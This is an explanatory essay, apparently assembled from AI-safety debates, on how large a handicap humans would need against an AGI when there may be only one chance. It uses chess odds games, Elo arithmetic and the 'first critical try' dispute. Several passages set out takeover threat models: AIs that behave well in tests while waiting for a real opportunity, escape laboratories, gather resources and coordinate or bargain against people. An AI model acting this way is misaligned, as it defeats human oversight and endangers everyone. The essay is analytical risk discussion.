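# Estimating the Handicap Humans Would Need Against an AGI When There May Be Only One Chance

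## The question and the terms it needs

A chess player can have a competitive game against a much weaker opponent by starting with pieces missing. Chess players call this giving odds. It is one kind of handicap, which is an advantage given to the weaker side, or a restriction put on the stronger side, to even a contest. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, use this idea to ask how large an advantage humans would need in a conflict with an AI more capable than themselves.

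Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) to an amateur trying to beat a chess grandmaster. Miles argued that going into the details of such a fight was pointless because "you just cannot expect to ...". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal quoted that line and answered that an amateur can beat a grandmaster if given an extra queen. With that advantage, titotal, a casual player, had won most of a short series of games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person.

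The reply was that superior skill does not settle the outcome by itself, since Stockfish mostly lost when it played without its queen. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the gap in resources as well as the gap in skill. From there, titotal went further and argued that for any level of intelligence, some imbalance of resources makes the task too hard. This is difficult to deny at the extreme, since an AI with no electricity computes nothing. But such an AI is also useless, so the interesting quantity is the smallest handicap that keeps people safe while the AI still does useful work.

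The essay's harshest critics and titotal disagree less than they seem to about the size of that handicap. titotal concedes that the games reveal very little about what advantage over a real AGI would be equivalent to a queen. A commenter on the copy posted as *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, wrote that we learn "basically nothing" about the real threshold from the chess one.

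This exchange mixes two questions: how large an advantage would be enough, and whether people could find the right size as chess players do, by trying, failing and adjusting. As a child, titotal played chess against his father, a strong tournament player, and the games became fun again once his father played without a queen. If that handicap had been too small, his father could have removed a rook as well the next evening. A lost game did no harm and helped them choose the next handicap, so they didn't need a theory of how much a queen is worth to a child. A contest against an AI that is trying to take control might be a critical try, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. In that case, people would need a theory of how large an advantage is enough before the contest began.

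### Break-even handicaps and the Elo formula

The break-even handicap is the handicap at which a given weaker player scores 50% against a given stronger one. It depends on both players, which matters for AI because "more capable than people" covers a wide range. A handicap that would be enough against an early AGI might be useless against a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Conversely, even if a vastly superhuman AI could win from an extreme disadvantage, some advantage might still let humans defeat a weaker AI, as the comment announcing titotal's essay as a featured post on LessWrong pointed out.

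Chess players can put numbers on all this because they have the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a player whose opponent's rating is D points higher, the expected score E is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

When the players are equally rated, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is one half. With a deficit of 400 points, the power is 10 and E is 1/11, or about 0.09, which means the weaker player can expect about nine points from a hundred games. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against that player by ten. titotal's essay gives estimated ratings of about 1100 for its writer and 3549 for Stockfish 14, and that gap of 2,449 points gives the writer one chance in roughly 1.3 million.

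A handicap fits into the same formula if its value can be expressed in rating points. If it is worth H points to the weaker player, the effective rating gap is D − H, and the players are evenly matched when H equals D. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many games at knight odds against students, gave estimates of this kind, which titotal quotes. The table lists them with the score that the Elo formula predicts for the weaker player without a handicap.

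| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player who breaks even at knight odds | Gap in points | Weaker player's expected score without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 | 0.03 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 | 0.09 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 | 0.15 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 | 0.24 |

The same knight is worth 600 rating points in one pairing and 200 in another. Kaufman thought it was worth around a thousand when the weaker player is near the level of an international master (about 2400), and perhaps fifty for an average eight-year-old. An extra piece helps weak players less because they are likely to lose it again by mistake. This is also how titotal explains losing to their father at queen odds as a child and beating Stockfish at queen odds as an adult.

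Breaking even in a contest for control of the world would mean losing half the time, so anyone building a defence would want a margin, the amount by which the defence exceeds what its builders think necessary. Under the formula, to expect 99% of the points instead of 50%, the weaker player needs a handicap worth about 800 rating points more than the rating gap, since 400 × log₁₀(99) is roughly 798. Those extra 800 points are more than Kaufman's value for a knight in games between players rated 2400 and 1800.

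### What humans would have on their side

The most tangible human advantage is control of the physical things an AI runs on. titotal points out that an AI caught early would still depend on people for servers and electricity, and that the world's armies could combine against it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence would be subject to conservation of energy, as we are, so any AGI would need an energy industry. Humans would not necessarily run that industry.

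Humans' greater numbers also look like an advantage, though a less certain one. The same forum post favors AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, against all the world's grandmasters playing together. If that is right, adding players does not add much skill. Humans also might not stay in the majority. The Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with only human-level ability could come to outnumber humans and hold more resources, and could then have the advantage if they coordinated. On that argument, the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

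People also have the first move, since they decide when to switch a system on and can prepare beforehand. Keeping the initiative afterwards depends on noticing that a conflict has begun. One reader replied under titotal's essay that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, because a hostile AGI would be unlikely to reveal itself when it is weakest. Speed is also a greater advantage outside chess, where players don't take turns and a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent doesn't have to wait for a reply.

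The remaining advantage is whatever restrictions people place on the AI itself. Containment is any limit on what an AI can reach, know or do that is designed to hold even if the AI works against it. A rule that the AI follows only while it is willing to is therefore not containment. People might also have other AIs on their side, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent but more controllable AI, working with humans, could defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

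Chess players can add up their advantages in a rough common unit, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side has 39 points without the king, so a player who receives queen odds starts with 39 points against 30. Even this unit is sometimes misleading. For example, titotal found that a rook helped much less than two bishops, which are nominally worth only one point more, because the rook spends the opening shut in a corner. The advantages people might have over an AI don't have even a rough common unit. One could measure the power supply in megawatts, the armies in soldiers and the head start in days, but nobody knows how many days of warning make up for a given loss of control over data centres. Some of the advantages also depend on one another, since the ability to cut the power doesn't help if nobody sees a reason to use it.

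A chess handicap is also convenient because it stays fixed. The missing queen returns only if a pawn reaches the far end of the board, and both players know that rule. Several commenters on LessWrong thought this was the weakest part of the analogy. One argued that a cleverer but poorer party would do best to avoid an open fight, and would instead cooperate, make alliances, deceive, hide and gather resources until the imbalance was gone. The essay lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the features of the real world that favour the more intelligent side. Estimating the handicap at the start of a conflict would therefore not be enough without also estimating how fast the AI could reduce it.

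### What an estimate has to contain

Chess players can say that a knight handicap evens a game between players rated 2400 and 1800 because they have a measure of each side's strength, a rule for how much advantage offsets a given gap in strength, and past games to check the rule against. An estimate of the handicap people need against an AGI would require the same three things. Evidence from games, wars, engineering or trials on current AI can be useful even if it supplies only one of these, but it helps to ask which one it supplies and for what range of strength.

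Strength is hard to measure because Elo ratings are calculated from results, and there are no results of contests between humanity and an AGI. Scores on mathematics or programming tests only show what a system can do when nobody is resisting. Even in chess, one number doesn't capture everything. In a discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one participant describes composed positions a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve because they see that every move is forced, while the branching of possible moves defeats the computer. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles returned to the question of how far an AI might surpass people. He reasoned that because culture changes far faster than biology, our ancestors would have built a technological civilisation about as soon as they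 were clever enough, so humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could do it. His argument suggests that intelligence could go far beyond ours, but it doesn't establish how many rating points an actual AI would gain.

Miles and titotal disagree mainly about the trading rule, which depends on the game. A commenter on LessWrong observed that anyone who knows the basics of noughts and crosses can draw against any AI, because intelligence past a low threshold doesn't help. Chess leaves more room for intelligence to help, and on this view the physical world leaves vastly more. The commenter compared humans in the "game" of real life to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and still forgetting the rules. If that is right, Kaufman's estimates are bad news, because by those estimates an extra piece helps a beginner very little.

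Another commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson from the size of the real world. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still be hardly any better at predicting the weather a year ahead, because small uncertainties grow until they make the prediction unreliable. In a single contest with that kind of uncertainty, intelligence might matter less than it does in chess, and information and resources might matter more. Both arguments are plausible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an advantage is worth more or less outside chess. The rate also depends on the opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event after which even a rook handicap no longer seems to guarantee a master a win against an engine that specialises in odds games.

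Kaufman could trust the estimate for knight odds because it rested on a great many games near the break-even point. The figure of one in 1.3 million for titotal against Stockfish has no such support, because it comes from applying the formula far beyond the rating gaps between people who normally play each other. The essay calls such estimates crude and offers the guess that the true chance is about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in the program. People could in principle find out by playing several million games. With an AGI, they would most need to see games near the break-even point, and by definition they would lose half of those.

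## The argument that there is only one chance

The argument that people cannot find their handicap against an AGI by trial and error, as chess players do, has four premises:

1. At some point, one or more AIs could take over if they tried.
2. People cannot rehearse that situation, because any rehearsal they could survive losing would differ from it.
3. People could not undo a failure in that situation.
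4. What people learn beforehand will not be enough.

Someone who accepts only premises 1 to 3 thinks people will face a critical try, but may still expect them to succeed. Premise 4 makes the argument pessimistic. People who argue about "one chance" often don't say whether they include premise 4, which explains much of the disagreement described below.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes partly through trial and error, because those disasters happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People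 would instead need to anticipate new threats and be willing to pay to prevent them. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence which, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

This is premise 3 in a general form. It applies to asteroids and nuclear war as much as to AI, so it can't show that AI is especially hard to get right.

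Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a version of this argument specific to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Its third point, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes at length in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), is that people must achieve alignment on the "first critical try" with an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone. Alignment means getting an AI to have goals that its makers would be content for it to pursue. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems beforehand. He also thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed everything, they would find out within a century which ideas worked, but that the problem is far more dangerous without those retries.

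A short question posted on LessWrong, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, pairs this point with another from the same list, that whatever alignment people train into an AI under safe conditions has to carry over to very different, dangerous ones. Premises 2 and 4 apply here.

Yudkowsky published a much longer version, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), on 4 May 2026. It adds cases in which careful people lost something they couldn't get back, including two Mars missions and France's defence in 1940. He also proposes the word "irretrievability" because, in his experience, people who work on AI safety tend to misunderstand "one shot".

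### Why people cannot rehearse the decisive case

Suppose an investor tests whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. A person who plans to steal the billion will happily return the ten. Yudkowsky uses this example because the borrower doesn't have to become any cleverer between the two loans, only to see which sum is worth stealing. An AI in a safe test is in a similar position, since it has no real opportunity to take over and, if it reasons correctly, knows that. One would therefore expect good behaviour in the test both from a trustworthy AI and from one that is waiting for a real opportunity.

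Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, pointed out in the comments on *Irretrievability* that most engineers don't face this difficulty, because a rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is being launched for real. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 during tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other parts of the program, and nobody can read the code. Kokotajlo also thinks a test can mislead without any deception. An AI that runs an entire research programme would encounter ideas and arguments that it had never encountered in testing, and it might change its mind.

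Taken literally, premise 2 is almost trivially true, because no rehearsal is identical to the event. Kokotajlo treats being a first try as a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit, launched when nothing had yet reached space, was very much a first try. An eleventh flight of a capsule built exactly like ten successful ones hardly counts, even if the astronauts are new. The premise therefore matters only if the differences between rehearsal and reality are large enough to change the result.

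Taking small steps doesn't guarantee that the early ones will reveal anything about the later ones. One commenter gave the example of people who fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb with a tenth of that yield, and then one with a fifth, would not help them unless they had some reason to think that the small explosions reveal something about the large one.

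### Which AIs could take over

Premise 1 covers more than a single very powerful machine. Carlsmith shows this by distinguishing four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take control from people | What this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from other AIs | That AI tries |
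| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to act together | All of them join in |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs acting separately | All of them seek power within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs acting separately | All of them seek power within a long period |

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid ever facing a unilateral advantage, and should aim to. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI, by spreading power widely and improving their defences as AI improves. That would be much harder if one AI started far ahead of the others or could copy and improve itself very quickly.

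But the rest of the world would probably rely on AIs to stay strong enough. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work no human understands might take another AI that does. The more people protect themselves this way, the more power the AIs hold collectively. Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is likely, though not certain, to arise eventually if development continues unabated. Some of the protection could come from software without goals of its own, or from technology that people can check for themselves. People could also deny the AIs the private channels they would need to agree on a plan, although this looks difficult with highly superintelligent AIs working in settings that people can't follow.

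This complicates titotal's suggestion that controllable AIs could help people defeat a rogue one. Such AIs help people only while they stay on the human side. If one worth a knight (3 points) changes sides, people lose 3 points and their opponents gain 3, so the balance shifts by 6.

AIs could also take control away from people without coordinating. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from a laboratory and gathers resources in one country, while another, possibly a rival, does the same elsewhere without having heard of the first. It would be a remarkable coincidence if many AIs did this at the same instant, but they could have a common reason to do it within days or weeks of each other. A war or natural disaster could make people vulnerable and an attempt more attractive to all of the AIs. One AI's visible attempt could have the same effect, and others might join in the hope of sharing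 the gains. Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent this, so Carlsmith considers uncoordinated attempts within a short period harder to avoid than coordinated ones.

Over a long period, cases would not need to coincide as closely to cause a disaster, but people would also have more time to correct each one. If the two escapes in the example happened six months apart, people might have regained full control before the second. Carlsmith therefore thinks the long-term version is easier to avoid than the short-term one.

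These advantages may not begin on any particular day. A takeover attempt has some probability of success, just as a chess player has an expected score, and each new AI could be slightly more likely to succeed than the last. Carlsmith notes that people might not know when the first critical try was happening. One reader of the essay thought the push for more capable AI would squeeze out meaningful human control before an AI gained a decisive advantage. If so, people could miss their chance while premise 1 was still false.

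A developer might hope to avoid all four kinds by showing that its AIs are too weak or too restricted to take over. Carlsmith expects many near-term arguments that AI systems are safe to take this form, and he points out that anyone who relies on such a claim to prevent disaster is making a critical try with respect to that claim. An estimate of the handicap is a claim of this sort. If people release an AI because they have calculated that their containment would hold, and they are wrong, they may not find out until they have lost.

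### Which failures people could recover from

People could still fix many of the things that might go wrong with an advanced AI. Carlsmith mentions that people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* observed that an AI can fail to be aligned without scheming, that is, without pretending to share its makers' goals in order to gain power later. It might cheat on its tasks or clumsily apply what it learned to a new situation, and people could survive that. The danger of failing at alignment therefore depends heavily on how often such failures produce a schemer. Yudkowsky accepts that people can imagine survivable mistakes, but replies that his subject is the severe ones and that imagining survivable ones doesn't help with those.

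Another commenter asked whether people would get more than one chance at any extinction problem. If "only one chance" just means that extinction is permanent, it adds nothing to the word "extinction". This is a fair objection, and the best answer came from a reader who defined a critical try by its effect on later attempts. If a rocket fails to deflect an asteroid while there is still time to launch another, the first launch wasn't a critical try, even though the asteroid sets a time limit. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. Switching on a superintelligence is also a critical try in this sense, because it could prevent people from ever switching on another.

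Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A founder whose company fails can start another, but usually with less money and a worse reputation. A reader who made this comparison thought it more accurate to say that people can try again but can't undo the effects of the previous try, which may make the problem harder.

It is less clear whether other AIs would stop one that had turned against people. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that an AI able to overpower humanity with radically new technology would not appear in a world like today's, because other AIs would come first. Those AIs would either have already killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. He also argued that aligned AIs could use up the easy opportunities for growth that a rogue AI would need to expand explosively.

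Yudkowsky replies that plans of this kind are part of the single attempt. If people arrange for AIs to keep one another in check and the whole arrangement fails, everyone dies and nobody can try another. He compares such an arrangement to an aeroplane's wings, which keep the plane in the air without making it weightless. He also expects the arrangement to fail, because superintelligences could make a deal among themselves that leaves people with nothing.

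The reply is right about what counts as the attempt, but that doesn't make the attempt any more likely to fail. If people had three independent safeguards and each failed one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. That would still be a single attempt, and a fairly safe one. But the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and AIs that coordinate, or that respond to the same crisis, do not. So the expectation that superintelligences would bargain with one another supports Yudkowsky's case more than the observation that there is only one attempt does.

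### What having one chance leaves open

Carlsmith points out that people make critical tries all the time. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and if they are wrong, they can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. Every existential risk, by definition, rules out learning from failure, but that alone need not worry us when failure is very unlikely.

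People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. He attributes such successes to earlier work at lower stakes, in conditions similar enough to the real ones to make people confident. A core part of the worry about AI is that such preparation won't be possible, but that is separate from the claim that there is only one chance.

A try can have an uncertain outcome without being difficult. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time were concerned that it would ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, so the test could not have ended the world however badly the physicists carried it out. Carlsmith thinks some decisions about AI could be like this. Developers might be unsure whether their AI is scheming even though their training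 method never produces schemers. They would then be safe without having solved anything. But since they couldn't know this, going ahead at a serious subjective risk would still be reckless.

The AI might have only one chance as well. Under *Irretrievability*, several readers discussed whether a takeover attempt is a critical try for the AI that makes it. One observed that a war is a single attempt for both sides and one of them often wins. Another added that the odds are closer to 50% in a single game than in a best-of-five match. For example, a player who wins 30% of individual games, with no draws, wins only about 16% of best-of-five matches. So having only one game, by itself, favours the weaker player, probably humans here.

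That is of little use if the gap in strength is large enough. As one reader put it, a single game of chess against a baby isn't a risky undertaking. It also assumes that the AI stops after one failure. A reader who was fairly optimistic about controlling AIs guessed that they might get somewhere between 10 and 1,000 attempts, for instance because people don't notice a failed one or don't react to it strongly enough. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, then the chance that at least one of 100 succeeded would be

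$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

People might also have to pass more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects a series of AI generations, each helping to build and test the next, and thinks several of them will have to be right the first time. He would give people about a two-thirds chance on a single critical try if the usual over-optimism were the only other problem. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, and with five it is 87%. Kokotajlo expects the series to end once AIs have found a reliable way to align their successors. The name "only one chance" is therefore slightly misleading, since there may be several tries, with only one chance at each.

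### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

The claim that people have one chance is compatible with their learning things beforehand. Yudkowsky says so plainly in *Irretrievability*, where he writes that earlier missions and scientific knowledge helped NASA's engineers, and that the lost Mars probe would have failed much sooner without that help. He objects strongly to the idea that he wants people to solve alignment by pure theory.

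The argument also allows for a slow defeat. Yudkowsky imagines a French general who is reassured because the German army can only cross the border one battalion after another. That helps France only if it can learn from the first battalion and rebuild its defences before the rest arrive. A commenter restated this in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. A system is lost once it drifts faster than its controller can correct it, whatever the drift's absolute speed. Even slow drift can be fatal if nobody notices it or the means of correction has broken.

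The speed of AI progress therefore matters, but it isn't decisive. A slow takeover would give people more time to respond, but they would also need to know it was under way and have an effective response. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. He is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but not because he thinks a takeover would be slow.

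### Who misread whom

Most of the argument since 2022 has been about the first of these confusions. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented that Yudkowsky's framing played down the importance of trial and error when the tries aren't critical. Two years later, Carlsmith similarly argued that people can still learn from failures that don't destroy them. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued with Yudkowsky over whether the dangerous situation would really differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

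Yudkowsky came to see responses of this kind as a refusal to listen. *Irretrievability* accuses unnamed opponents of making "extraordinary efforts" to misinterpret a simple idea, and calls people who reason as they do "disaster monkeys". In the first comment, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Shlegeris as examples. He thought all four had misrepresented the point to some degree, though he later judged Shlegeris's case to be somewhat different and said he was unsure about Carlsmith. Another commenter, who didn't think Shlegeris had misrepresented anything, compared the mistake to a conversation in which Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob complains that she is playing down how selling paintings pays the rent, when she had asked whether they would sell enough.

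Other readers defended the four. One pointed out that they couldn't have misrepresented a post from 2026, since they were responding to the list from 2022 or the debate around it. This reader reread the list and rated Christiano's summary "25% strawman", a mild exaggeration, and the other three zero. Others suspected Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim, that alignment could be very hard, while believing a much stronger one.

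The 2022 list partly supports both sides. It says that people can gather information from weaker systems, so Christiano's wording is too strong if it refers to the list alone. But the list's later points are so negative about whether alignment will survive the move to dangerous conditions that a reader could reasonably conclude that the information wouldn't be worth much.

Marks made the most useful contribution to the discussion. He now believes that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from, so there will be critical tries. He thinks that probability depends to an important degree on what people do beforehand with weaker AIs, by studying them, getting useful work out of them and making the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar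 those AIs are to the ones that follow. Marks accepts everything in the one-chance argument except premise 4, and he thought that *Irretrievability* had done nothing to settle whether that premise is true. Another commenter had already called the disagreement quantitative, and the story about the rent supports the same conclusion.

### The dispute over how much transfers

The two sides disagree about transfer, or how well lessons from safe trials hold in the dangerous case. Yudkowsky expects little transfer. Besides the AI's ability to tell a harmless test from a real opportunity, his main reason is that nobody understands how current AIs think. He compares their developers to alchemists, who knew many recipes that worked but couldn't predict which new ones would. NASA, by contrast, knew the relevant physics almost perfectly and still lost a probe on its way to Mars. He also argues that good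 engineers succeed at unforgiving projects partly by refusing the ones they don't understand well enough. The LessWrong question about *the “first critical try” problem* adds a simpler reason for doubt, that software very rarely works on its first test.

Kokotajlo's reasons have more to do with the people involved. AI companies are competing with one another, keep much of their evidence secret, and are inclined to believe that their own systems are safe. Even if careful developers could learn enough from weaker AIs, these companies might not take the time. He compares their haste to driving across a city at an average of 80 miles an hour instead of 30. Taking these pressures into account, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep racing as they plan to. He also suggests ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests would give developers experience closer to the critical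 try before they face it, and layers of monitoring would make a failure on that try less disastrous.

Christiano expects much more to transfer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that researchers already get feedback about what works from experiments on small-scale models of alignment failures and from standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they can't yet meet. He sees no reason alignment must survive one drastic jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. He also expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He thinks people will be able to check much of that work, since checking a solution is usually far easier than finding one.

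The two also disagree about problems that appear late. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence won't show up in weaker systems, and that one later problem will be an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Christiano answers that researchers can study that kind of deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the remaining problems. If they fail, people have already lost, so the problems the deception would have hidden make no difference.

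Christiano agrees that people usually solve technical problems by being forced to confront their failures. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. So he and Kokotajlo both worry that people won't use the evidence they could have, while Yudkowsky doubts that the evidence would be good enough even if they did.

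There is also some disagreement about who has the burden of proof. A commenter drawing on forecasting research argued that hardly anything is truly unique, that people can usually learn from similar cases, and that anyone who predicts a sudden break with all earlier experience should have to argue for it. Yudkowsky thinks the break is the obvious expectation. To him, going from an AI that can't kill everyone to one that can is plainly a larger step than going from a test chamber on Earth to space.

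Another reader suggested that the two sides have different curves in mind for how the probability of success on a critical try depends on how closely earlier tries resembled it. If the probability stays low until the resemblance is almost perfect, having only one chance is a strong reason for pessimism, but if it rises early, a moderately good rehearsal helps a lot. Nobody in the exchange gave numbers for such a curve for AI.

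In chess, a handicap's value measured at one level of play can be wrong at another. Someone who had seen knight odds only in games between weak players would estimate the knight's value at about a third of Kaufman's figure for strong players. That error is on the safe side, because the handicap helps the weaker player more than expected. If people measured a handicap against weak AIs and then used it against a stronger one, they wouldn't know in advance how large the error was, or in which direction.

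## Chess games in which the engine starts with fewer pieces

In 2023, titotal took an extra queen against Stockfish and won nine games out of ten. By December 2025, a player needed to be close to International Master strength, about 1,300 rating points above titotal, to break even in fast games at the same odds against a different engine. Unlike Stockfish, that engine was trained to beat people from positions it ought to lose.

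### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal played on Lichess, a free chess website, against Stockfish 14 at its highest setting. The program had one second for each move, while the essay gives no limit for titotal's own thinking time. titotal's rating of about 1100 came from an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings to the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

With queen odds, titotal lost one game in ten, after blundering the queen. With odds of two bishops, titotal lost the first and third games and won the second and fourth. With rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. With knight odds, titotal lost every game.

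The Elo formula can turn these scores into ratings. Someone who scores a fraction E against an opponent rated 3549 is performing at a rating of

$$R = 3549 + 400\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

Subtracting titotal's own 1100 from R gives the value of the handicap in rating points.

| Odds | titotal's score | Rating that this score implies | Value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 2% | 2873 | 1,773 |
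| Two bishops | 50% | 3549 | 2,449 |
| Queen | 90% | 3931 | 2,831 |

The essay's figures are the same for two bishops and nearly the same for the queen. For rook odds, the essay gives a rating of about 2750, which would fit a score of 1%. If the draw counts as half a point, titotal scored about 3% at rook odds, and that implies a rating of 2945.

All these numbers are rough. Someone who wins nine games out of ten could plausibly have a true winning rate from 56% to more than 99%, a range of about 1,000 rating points. Two wins in four games leave even more uncertainty. But luck can't explain the result at queen odds, since titotal would have had almost no chance on equal terms.

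titotal's method was to avoid risks and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, this turns a 30% lead in material into a 50% lead once all the bishops and knights are gone, and it leaves the engine with fewer pieces with which to set traps.

### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Some evidence suggests that a human master would have done about as well as Stockfish at these odds. In *Human odds games*, koedem (2019) asked a computer-chess forum which handicaps suit which rating gaps. Larry Kaufman, who was rated about 2400, replied that in his experience a player who broke even with him at queen odds, with roughly ten minutes each, was about 1000 strength.

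Stockfish is more than 1,100 points stronger than Kaufman, but the extra skill seems to have gained it little or nothing at queen odds. titotal's 90% score implies that Stockfish would have broken even with someone rated about 720, or about 1060 if titotal's true winning rate was only 56%. titotal may have spent longer thinking than Kaufman's opponents did, which would partly explain why Stockfish's extra skill didn't help more.

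The likely reason is that Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. In a lost position, every move loses against the best reply, so this assumption does little to help an engine choose. Brunetti and Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, argued about a position of this kind, in which Black had two losing moves, one that gave up a rook and one that allowed a forced checkmate if White found a sacrifice that even a grandmaster could miss. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook, which at least avoided an immediate mate. Kaufman preferred to risk the mate, reasoning that a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance.

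Kaufman's choice is an example of opponent-specific play, which targets the errors a particular kind of opponent tends to make instead of assuming a perfect opponent. In 2023, titotal had suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by setting traps that an amateur would find difficult.

### How developers trained an engine to give odds

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a free engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Its neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in a position and suggests moves worth examining. A search then explores those moves and the possible replies. To make Lc0 better at odds games, its developers worked first on the estimates, then on the network, and finally on the search.

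The developers began with a setting called contempt, which Lc0 (2023) introduced. It specifies how many rating points stronger than its opponent the engine is. The engine then rates a complicated position higher for the stronger side, even if the position would be equal between two perfect players, because the weaker side is more likely to make a mistake. For knight odds, the developers suggested a setting of 250 points.

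Contempt alone made Lc0 good at knight odds but fairly weak at queen odds. In early 2024, the Lc0 project estimated that its queen-odds bot played rapid games at about 1800 on Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than FIDE's. One obstacle was that the network had learned from games that start with all the pieces. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), it seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board, and so neglected weaknesses in its pawns.

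The developers therefore trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human players. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, later networks needed only 100,000 to 500,000 such games because they started from an existing strong network. The imitators were also networks, trained on human games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, says the two sides never switch colours. As a result, the new network learns how to give odds with one colour and how people play with the other.

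The third change was to the search. Normally an engine keeps revising its view of what the opponent will do. As it looks further ahead it expects better replies, until it expects the opponent to see through every trap and so stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a search that stops making these revisions at a certain point, though only for the opponent's moves. It examines the opponent's replies in the normal way until it has made N visits to the position. After that, it assumes that the opponent will choose reply a with probability

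$$P(a) = \frac{n_a}{N}$$

where n_a is the number of those N visits that went to reply a. Suppose N is 40, and the engine has spent 30 visits on a natural-looking capture and 10 on a quiet retreat. From then on, it expects the capture three times out of four, even if deeper search reveals that the capture loses at once. The engine's own moves still get the full search.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the percentage of games that the engine won.

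| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

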